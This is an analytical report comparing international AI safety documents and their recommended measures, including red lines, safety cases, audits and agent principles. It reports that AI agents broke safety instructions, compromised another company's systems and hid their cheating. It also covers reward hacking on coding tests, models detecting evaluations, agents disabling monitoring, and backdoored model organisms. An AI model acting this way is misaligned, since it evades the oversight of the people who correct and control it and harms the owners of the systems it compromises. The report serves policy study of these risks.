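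The Panel's members give no probability or date for a severe loss of control and do not predict that one will happen, but they refuse to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. They also say that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. This position is sensible, but governments still have no numerical estimate, as was the case in February.

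The press release offers two interpretations of what went wrong. The default one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and safeguards fell behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. A skeptic can agree with every fact in the brief and accept only the first interpretation, which calls for better security. A worried reader will think the second matters more, because better security may fail against agents that understand it and plan around it. The forecasters' experience suggests that many people on both sides will keep roughly the same views.

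### Which of the February 2026 statements are out of date?

Some of the limits of AI agents that Bengio and colleagues described no longer hold. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour but failed on longer ones. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The International AI Safety Report's account of how fast AI agents were improving has been a better guide to later progress than its half-hour figure for their limits. The report said that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The October 2025 update put that length at just over two hours, counting tasks that agents completed half the time. Two doublings in the next 14 months would bring it to about eight hours, or a full working day.

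The incident also made another statement outdated, namely that AI systems had shown the behaviours relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary forms and in specific laboratory settings. Although OpenAI's agents were in training and evaluation when they broke the rules, they compromised real systems, some of which belonged to another company.

Other February statements have held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems had shown only in certain laboratory settings that they could keep running despite attempts to shut them down. The summer's events do not contradict this, since people did stop the agents. The claim that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control is harder to judge. It may still be true under the Report's strict definition, but Bengio and colleagues' main reason for it, that agents could not yet work on their own for long, is much weaker now.

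## What did the Singapore Consensus agree on in 2025 and 2026?

Contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* agree on which problems are worth researching, but not always on which should come first, as the second edition acknowledges (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out the original list. Many of the topics resemble those in the 2015 research agenda.

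### The 2025 agenda

The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing the risks of an AI system, developing the system safely, and controlling it after release.

Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. For example, researchers might give two groups of novices the same biology task and let only one group use a chatbot. To let outsiders test a model without giving them a chance to steal it, Song and colleagues want double-blind testing, in which the testers cannot see the model's weights and the company cannot see which tests they run. They also want better metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests are imprecise and hard to repeat. More precise tests would reduce the need for large safety margins.

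The development area follows the usual steps of safety engineering. Developers specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.

Specifying what an AI system should do is hard because the system can follow the wording of its instructions without doing what people intended. In one case, an AI system looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. Specification is even harder when people want different things from the same system. Song and colleagues call that disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, but think researchers could borrow ways of managing it from institutions such as voting.

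The Singapore Consensus suggests making AI systems easier to control by limiting at least one of three properties, which are autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little intelligence. Both are easy to control, and the hardest systems to control have all three properties. Another design problem is making safeguards survive tampering, since someone who downloads a model could often undo them with only dozens of steps of further training on harmful data.

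For verification, researchers can build "model organisms", named after the laboratory mice that medical researchers give a disease to test a cure. They train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, then check whether a safety method can detect the flaw. The more ambitious aim is to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, which nobody could yet do for the most advanced models.

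Control covers what happens once a system is running. Off switches need research because a self-driving car, for example, has to hand over to something else before shutting down, and a more capable system might act to prevent the shutdown. In scalable oversight, people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. For example, two strong systems might debate so that each exposes the other's errors. Researchers could also build mechanisms into computer chips that record who is running what, where and how much.

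### Defence in depth

Both editions organise their topics using defence in depth, an engineering approach that relies on several imperfect safeguards instead of one perfect one. To keep a model from helping someone make a bioweapon, for example, a company might remove dangerous texts from its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and filter its answers. If those safeguards fail, a DNA supplier might still refuse to sell the DNA needed to make the weapon.

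No safeguard looks strong enough alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that participants in one large competition found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. In a hypothetical system, three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they fail independently, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats all of them, one in ten still does. Safeguards that depend on similar AI models may therefore protect people much less than the same number of independent ones.

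### Areas of mutual interest

Song and colleagues argue that some safety research gives little competitive advantage, so rival companies and countries can benefit from sharing it even if they keep other research to themselves. They call these topics areas of mutual interest and compare them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Rivals share an interest in preventing accidents because an accident can put people off a whole technology, whoever caused it.

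The comparison works better for companies than for hostile states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), the paper behind the idea, offers a closer precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

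Bucknall and colleagues, who include Bengio and Mindermann, identify four risks of cooperating with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They then look for these risks in four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Why rivals might share it | How sharing could still backfire |
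|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a developer used | It can confirm a claim without improving anyone's AI | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a rival may build in a hidden way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies |
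| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | Research in different countries becomes easier to combine | A rival may use the computers to build more capable or harmful AI |
| Evaluations | They measure AI systems and do not directly improve them | A test for a dangerous skill gives a rival something to aim at |

Bucknall and colleagues judged cooperation easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they thought all four worth attempting. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus nevertheless cite their paper in support of sharing "risk evaluations". The paper only partly supports this, because it sees little danger in sharing tests for false or biased content but some in sharing tests for cyberattack skills, which matter more to people worried about catastrophe.

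Song and colleagues made a similar distinction. They thought a country might want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. The corresponding passage in 2026 omits this caution about methods, although the executive summary makes a general exception for sensitive intellectual property.

### Could sharing safety research help a competitor?

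It could, because some of the most successful safety techniques have also made AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Similarly, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" brought out abilities they might otherwise have missed, and developers now build that instruction into some products.

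AI agents pose the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to selling agents. If so, a company that finds a way to stop criminals hijacking its agents has a valuable product and a good reason to keep the method secret. As safety becomes more commercially important, it gets harder to argue that companies lose little by sharing their methods.

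The argument is stronger for things that become more useful as more people adopt them. For example, a system for identifying agents is of little use if only one company's agents carry identification. The argument also holds for filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data, since no developer benefits from having that material.

The 2026 edition applies the label to more topics, including those filters, chip-based verification, communication standards for agents, and managing the risks of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The label may not fit the last topic. Every country may suffer if criminals misuse these models, but a company whose business depends on releasing them would lose more from restrictions than one that keeps its models private. Bucknall and colleagues did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area, so we can't conclude from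 their paper that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### What changed in 2026

The most visible change in 2026 is a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing for AI failures and misuse that aren't prevented. In 2025 this was a short passage in the control section. The new section includes faster repair of software flaws, shared incident reporting, and help for the public in recognising scams and propaganda. It also includes monitoring how AI spreads and who uses it, much of which was previously in the control section.

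Misuse is now more prominent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of flaws people found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They cite an estimate that the number of realistic AI-generated videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Their priorities include AI tools that help defenders more than attackers, and screening DNA orders.

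The Singapore Consensus also calls for more work on open-weight models, which it puts 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. The most promising safeguard may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In one study, a model trained this way was over ten times more resistant to later training on biological hazards than models protected by methods applied after the main training. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" such knowledge have been less successful, since several hundred steps of further training can restore it.

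Another group of priorities concerns AI that resists oversight. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 so often said it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Companies also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so researchers need ways to check the supervising AI.

The contributors list five directions that they say matter in all seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health:

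- agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk
- secure ways for outsiders to test AI systems
- sound safety procedures within organisations
- shared incident reporting
- chip-based mechanisms that let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets

How useful each of the five is depends on the situation. For example, secure access for testers matters a great deal for a private model but much less for one that anyone can already download.

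Some topics from 2025 no longer have their own headings in 2026, including metrology, model organisms, and corrigibility (how to build AI that lets people correct it or switch it off). Parts of these topics still appear elsewhere, such as in the passages on improving benchmarks.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The second edition came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It goes beyond research priorities and describes what developers and the organisations using agents should do now.

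| Principle | What it requires | State of practice in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs | Wide agreement, with tools already in use |
| Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted and for whom | Cloud companies offer it, and common standards are in development |
| Auditability | Keep records from which investigators can reconstruct events | Logging is common, but the logs themselves need protection |
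| Validated deployment | Match testing and release conditions to the agent's autonomy and the stakes | Methods are still developing |
| Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Testing tools exist, but attacks through outside software remain a problem |
| Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that arise or spread when agents interact | Among the newest principles, with many open problems |
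| Runtime assurance | Check that an agent still behaves as it did when approved | Several companies have monitoring tools |
| Interruptibility | Let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions | Wide agreement on off switches, with work continuing on how to undo actions |
| Legibility | Make an agent's decisions understandable | Well established in regulation, but a model's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning |
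| Human oversight | Have people decide at set points, according to the risk | Common, but people tire of approving requests |

The most mature principles come from ordinary computer security. Anthropic applies least privilege by restricting which files its coding agent can change and which network connections it can make. Both restrictions are needed because a hijacked agent could otherwise send private data over the network or alter system files to escape its limits. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run with all its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent may also take over the computer.

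Multi-agent stability is harder because agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. One agent may treat another's false claim as an instruction, and the error can spread before anyone notices. Companies may also be unwilling to test their private agents together.

Human oversight becomes less reliable as agents do more, since someone who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop reading them. The companion report therefore recommends reserving human approval for risky or irreversible actions, and giving agents more freedom only as they prove reliable.

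Much of the evidence for these principles comes from companies' own documents and from the adoption of similar controls by several companies and governments. This evidence shows that the controls are practical, but not how much harm they prevent. The companion report also covers only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It leaves out agents that work as built but pursue misaligned goals, the kind that many people worried about loss of control fear most.

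### Events and arguments

Many of the 2026 changes were responses to recent events. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model in largely automated cyberattacks. Chatbots were also involved in the suicides of vulnerable users that year. The contributors responded with priorities for cyber defence and for broader testing before release. The rapid spread of OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social media site where AI agents interact, helped prompt the work on agents.

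Test results drove other changes. The new emphasis on biological weapons followed developers' tests that failed to rule out AI-enabled attacks, rather than an actual attack. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues inferred from these tests that a major attack might be possible within months or years. The finding that models can recognise tests also came from the laboratory.

A few additions rest mainly on arguments. One is "gradual disempowerment", a form of passive loss of control in which AI slowly gains economic, cultural and political influence. Another is a warning about "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no overall safety benefit. The contributors apply this warning to scalable oversight because companies could use it to build systems too capable for people to monitor. In 2025 they had listed scalable oversight as a priority with less caution. The concern that AI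 research could speed up beyond society's ability to manage it rests partly on evidence, since companies already use AI widely in their own research, but the acceleration itself is a forecast.

Researchers had argued for societal resilience before 2025, and the growing number of incidents then made it a higher priority. But incidents don't always show what needs research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues think existing methods could probably have prevented some of the recent ones, so they now also want researchers to study why companies failed to use those methods.

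## What have the international scientist dialogues asked for?

The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have asked governments to ban certain kinds of AI and to make developers prove that their most advanced systems are not among them. These demands go well beyond the Report and the Singapore Consensus. But the five statements differ a good deal, and the latest is mainly about criminals and terrorists using AI.

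### Oxford and Beijing

More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, and some of them signed a joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute. The *IDAIS-Oxford Statement* (IDAIS, 2023) calls on governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits. It also calls on leading AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

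The signatories also wanted red lines. Any AI system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. That would be nearly impossible once thousands of people had downloaded the model, so it matters that the signatories also wanted developers to satisfy regulators before release and, for the most advanced models, during training.

They did not say what the red lines were. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last column of the table gives the questions an inspector would face and is not part of the statement.

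| Red line | What it forbids | What an inspector would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copying or improving itself, or creating AI of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance | What counts as approval |
| Power-seeking | Acting to "unduly" increase its power and influence | How much power is undue |
| Help with weapons | Substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
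| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious, and whether a test can predict it |
| Deception | Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | What the system can really do |

The signatories proposed giving governments a reason to comply by making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. A careful company could then lose foreign customers because its government had weak laws.

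### What would make a red line enforceable?

Someone has to be able to tell when a system has crossed a red line, and words like "unduly" and "substantially" are easy to agree on but hard to apply. In a hypothetical weapons uplift study, 20% of novices might complete a laboratory step with only the internet and 30% with a model's help. A regulator would need to have decided in advance whether an increase of ten percentage points is too much, and whether success at that step is evidence of being able to make a weapon.

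The line on self-improvement has a different problem, because companies already use AI widely in their own research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. An engineer could explicitly approve a thousand changes that an AI system proposes for its successor without supervising much. Deception may be the hardest to police because a system that deceives its testers can pass their tests. An inspector would need evidence that the system could not fake, such as independent records of how it used its computing power.

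Whether the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how one reads the line's wording. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) describes AI agents that launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The line covers what a system is *able* to do, so the agents may have crossed it even if the losses were small. One could also argue that they never showed they could cause serious losses. No international body is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

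In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere can work out which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing trade secrets. But Dong thinks it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics, which affects where people draw the red lines.

### Venice and the burden of proof

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The participants made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

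One request was for emergency preparedness. An international body would bring national authorities together, and they would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. Another was for research on verification, so that states could check the claims of developers and eventually of each other, for example through mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted global funds for this work that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. This replaced their earlier request for a third of research budgets.

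The remaining proposal, a safety assurance framework, would shift the burden of proof to some developers. In most countries, a company can release software unless someone shows that it breaks a rule. Under the Venice proposal, a developer would have to submit a safety case if its model passed an early-warning threshold, a level of capability that suggests a red line may be near. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing.

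The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent tests, it could still give one about 1% of the time, because the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures. A regulator who has to prove danger would have no evidence of it, and the developer could release the model. If the developer instead had to show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million tests with no failures, and even those would mean little if the model behaved differently when tested.

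The Venice signatories accepted that testing gives only a rough picture of a model. They therefore wanted safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems to also cover the developer's incentives and accountability, and monitoring to continue after release. They also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

Probably no one could write a convincing safety case for the most advanced AI today. Taken literally, the requirement might therefore amount to a ban on such systems. If regulators instead accepted the best case companies could make, it might add little except paperwork. The Venice text doesn't specify how much confidence is required, so people who favor either approach could sign it.

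### Shanghai and London

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS website, the signatories wanted governments to require developers to test their models rigorously, have experts try to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release. They asked the international community to set red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also wanted more work on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards.

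Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that much of this was familiar. (Concordia AI is a Chinese safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement.) The main change was that earlier signatories had described the risks as largely in the future, while those in Shanghai wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. This was strong wording, since most of the evidence at the time came from laboratory tests.

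The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely, according to the full text published by Tsinghua AIR (2026). They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, with a "legal compact" to make the thresholds binding. They also wanted verified defenders to get early access to new models so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

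On biology, the scientists asked for mandatory screening of DNA orders and limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities and datasets. They also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers would not make the most important judgments alone.

The London statement has no list of red lines and mentions loss of control only briefly, as a later risk. A few months later, OpenAI's agents were still in training and testing, so a rule that applied only before release might have come too late for them. The Oxford and Venice signatories had asked for checks during training, which fit this case better.

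### Why do these meetings ask for more than larger panels?

The dialogues' small size is not the main reason their demands are so strong, though a few dozen people can agree on a text in three days more easily than a hundred can. A big group can also ask for a lot if those who disagree don't sign. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports an equally strong demand from a much larger group, and over 200 people signed the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

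The Dialogues are for scientists who want to reduce extreme risks, so their agreement that those risks need strong measures is not very surprising. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the Beijing statement, described remarkable agreement among the participants, according to Silicon UK. Participants at a 2025 gathering in Athens discussed a wider range of harms, including children's safety and human rights, and had more trouble agreeing. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) notes that its specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

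The signatories also don't need any government's approval, and nobody at the Dialogues has to defend the demands to a minister. The Report's mandate, by contrast, rules out recommendations.

Money from AI companies does not seem to explain the difference. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes none, but some signatories work for AI developers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety lists the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance as signatories of the Beijing red lines. Their signatures do not bind their companies, but they show that some people with a commercial interest in AI accepted the demands.

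### The Pugwash comparison

The Pugwash meetings began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in a manifesto that nuclear war could end humanity. Noema credits the meetings with a part in several arms control treaties, and they shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the institute has some stake in the comparison.

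A Cold War example shows what such meetings can achieve and where they fall short. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The scientists gave the negotiators a useful idea, but fear after the Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout probably did more to produce the treaty.

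AI development is harder to verify than nuclear testing in some ways. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run takes place inside a private data centre, and the resulting model fits on a few disks. The Venice signatories' interest in verification is therefore sensible, since a treaty without it would depend on trust.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) considered such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale AI risks. They drew on research about past events and "track II" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises such dialogues, so the paper is partly a case for his own work.

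### Has anyone adopted the demands?

Nobody has adopted the dialogues' most ambitious demands. No international body can yet enforce red lines, and there is no public sign that any leading developer spends a third of its research budget on safety. Parts of the less ambitious demands are now law, such as incident reporting in California, but many other people had asked for those too.

The closest match is a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, among other things. The lab tested 18 models against them. The framework covers four of the five Beijing red lines, all but power-seeking. Researchers from the lab had signed the Venice statement, so some influence is likely, but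 the Venice signatories said their thresholds built on voluntary commitments AI companies had already made.

Voluntary commitments have a poor record. By mid-2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed domestic safety commitments, according to Concordia AI. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier international commitments, agreed in Seoul in 2024, had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. This record supports the London signatories' preference for a legal compact.

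The Dialogues give scientists access to officials. Participants met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. Three signatories, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, are among the leaders of China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks that the Chinese government backs the institute mainly to have a part in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth.

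### How much do US–China relations limit the format?

Divisions between the United States and China limit what governments do with the scientists' statements more than what scientists can sign. In London in April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a text that said the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate. By July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described a growing split between the two governments.

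Their rhetoric is sometimes closer than their policies. MIRI quotes an official Chinese statement about ensuring that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known public remarks about loss of control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. According to the same analysis, China's leaders probably do not mean the same thing by it as safety researchers do. They may be thinking of control more broadly, including whether people keep their own judgment and power in a world full of AI.

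The rivalry may also have influenced the choice of subject in London. Both governments want to stop terrorists from making a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, and can say so without slowing their own AI industries much. A red line on self-improving AI is much harder for them to accept, because each would have to believe that the other was keeping to it. The signatories had another good reason to focus on cyberattacks, though, since new models had just become much better at them.

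## Which safety measures recur across the documents?

Seven safety measures appear in all four main sets of documents: testing models for dangers, letting outsiders audit them, setting risk thresholds, monitoring models after release, reporting incidents, safeguarding open-weight models, and making society more resilient. Support is less consistent for interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and for ways to verify that companies and states keep their commitments.

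The table compares the February 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the July 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A measure is "described" if a document explains it or assesses how well it works, "prioritised" if the document calls for more research on it, and "recommended" if the document calls for someone to adopt it.

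| Measure | The Report | Singapore Consensus | The Dialogues | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at Venice, Shanghai and London | Described |
| Outside audits | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at Oxford and Venice | Described |
| Risk thresholds | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at Venice and London | Described |
| Monitoring after release | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at Venice, Shanghai and London | Described |
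| Incident reporting | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at Oxford and Venice | Described |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at London | Described |
| Societal resilience | Described | Prioritised | Recommended at London | Described |
| Interpretability | Described | Partly prioritised | Absent at Venice and London | Described |
| Verification of commitments | No section of its own | Prioritised | Recommended at Venice and Shanghai | Absent from its findings |

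Outside audits come up in three of the documents, which treat them differently. The UN Panel reports that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Singapore Consensus calls on engineers to build secure ways for auditors to examine a model. IDAIS's Venice statement calls on states to require audits before release and to give auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records.

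Summaries of the documents often lose this difference. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, by the sustainable development think tank IISD, describes the Report as calling for stronger critical infrastructure and better tools to detect AI-generated content, although the Report avoids making recommendations.

### Same name, different measure

The documents agree less on some measures, such as risk thresholds, than the table suggests. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. According to the UN Panel, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed such thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside checks them. By contrast, the Venice thresholds would trigger a safety case, and the London ones would be legally binding. The Singapore contributors want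 research on where practical thresholds should lie.

None of the four groups proposes a number, so people who would set the bar at very different heights can all support "thresholds".

The row on open-weight models hides a similar disagreement. The Panel's members see advantages in these models for countries that do not build their own. A health ministry can run one without sending patient data abroad, and the developer cannot later cut off access. In the London text published by Tsinghua AIR, the signatories consider delays especially important for these models because nobody can undo a release.

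Both groups could probably accept filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, since the developer can still release the model. The London signatories ask for filtering, though they do not consider it a lasting solution on its own. A delay is harder to agree on because it takes something away from people who rely on open models.

Interpretability gets a mixed reception for a different reason, doubt about whether it works. The Panel's members think it is becoming more important, and they describe a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could use this on a private model only if the developer gave them deeper access than usual. The Singapore contributors are less confident that studying a model's inner workings beats simpler methods, and leave it out of all seven of their lists for policymakers. They do include keeping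 a model's written reasoning honest and readable, which the Panel also counts as interpretability.

The documents use "verification" in two senses, so comparing them by searching for the word can mislead. The Panel's members, who call verification an open challenge, mean checking that an AI system works as intended, while the Venice signatories mean checking that a developer or a foreign government is telling the truth. The two evidence assessments give this second kind little space, which is not very surprising, because chip-based methods for it are still mostly at the research stage and there is little evidence to assess.

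### What each measure offers people with different worries

Five measures recur in fairly similar form: evaluations, outside audits, monitoring, incident reporting and resilience. People accept them for different reasons. Some worry most about misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. Others worry about misalignment, or about harms that are already common, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

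**Evaluations** appeal to all sides because they can test the same model for different risks. People worried about misuse want to know whether it can help a novice grow a virus, those worried about misalignment want to know whether it will deceive its developers, and those worried about present harms may want to know whether it is safe in languages other than English. The UN Panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This agreement on evaluations may not last when a company has two weeks until launch and must choose which tests to run.

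**Outside audits** appeal to anyone who doubts that companies will judge their own products fairly. The Panel's members compare AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. An auditor can try to break a model's safeguards against misuse or look for discrimination that the developer had little reason to look for. People worried about misalignment have more reason to want audits as companies hand their safety checks to AI systems, because an outsider can ask whether any employee still understands the results. But people with different concerns may want different auditors. A government laboratory with security clearance is well placed to test whether a model can help with weapons, while a civil rights group is probably better at spotting unfair loan decisions.

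**Monitoring after release** catches problems that the tests missed. A provider can look for accounts used to plan cyberattacks and for users who seem distressed. Researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT forum found a sharp rise in discussion of emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. To guard against misalignment, the Venice signatories suggested automatic checks that would safely shut down a model operating outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

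The main difficulty is privacy, because a company may have to scan millions of people's conversations to find the few who want a pathogen. Someone worried mainly about surveillance could reasonably see that scanning as a harm in itself. The London signatories ask for safeguards on users' privacy, and the Panel's members note that companies have no common standard for analysing usage without exposing individuals.

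**Incident reporting** does not require agreement on a forecast, because reports describe events that have already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, and providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious ones. It is harder to decide which incidents should count. If an agent tried and failed to switch off its monitoring during a test, a rule that covers only deaths and large losses would miss it because nobody was hurt, but people worried about misalignment would want to know. The rule would also miss a case in which classmates shared a fake nude image of a teenager.

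**Societal resilience** has the advantage of not depending on the developer's help. If a hospital has repaired its software, it matters less which model an attacker used or whether the model's developer was careful. The London signatories list protective equipment, air filtration and antiviral drugs for the same reason. Measures against present harms include tools for spotting fake images and better public understanding of AI, though the Panel's members insist that AI literacy should not replace developers' responsibilities.

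Resilience helps less against misalignment. Patched software would slow down an escaped AI agent, as it would a criminal, but it would not help a company notice that an AI system was quietly sabotaging its safety research.

None of the five measures by itself stops anyone from building more capable AI, which probably makes them easier to accept.

### How independent are the documents?

The experts behind the table's four columns did not all reach their conclusions independently. The Singapore writers took their structure and many of their research proposals from the Report. Two of their three lead writers had also worked on the Report, Stephen Casper as a writer and Sören Mindermann as a scientific adviser to Bengio.

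The four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) all sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and all except Bengio are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. IDAIS lists Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories of its Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements.

The UN Panel is the most separate of the four, and most of its 40 members had no part in the other documents. Bengio is one link, and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Report.

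This overlap has an innocent explanation, since few people know the subject well and conveners want famous names. But it means that a row with four filled cells does not represent four independent endorsements. It would be more realistic to count the Report and the Singapore Consensus as a single source.

### What do experts say when they answer separately?

Surveys provide a partial check on these statements, because each person answers alone and doesn't have to agree on a text with others. The most detailed survey on research priorities is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Of the 515 researchers invited, mostly people who had written important papers in the field, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. It covered 105 areas of technical research, and respondents rated only those they knew about.

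For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

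| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Experts who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
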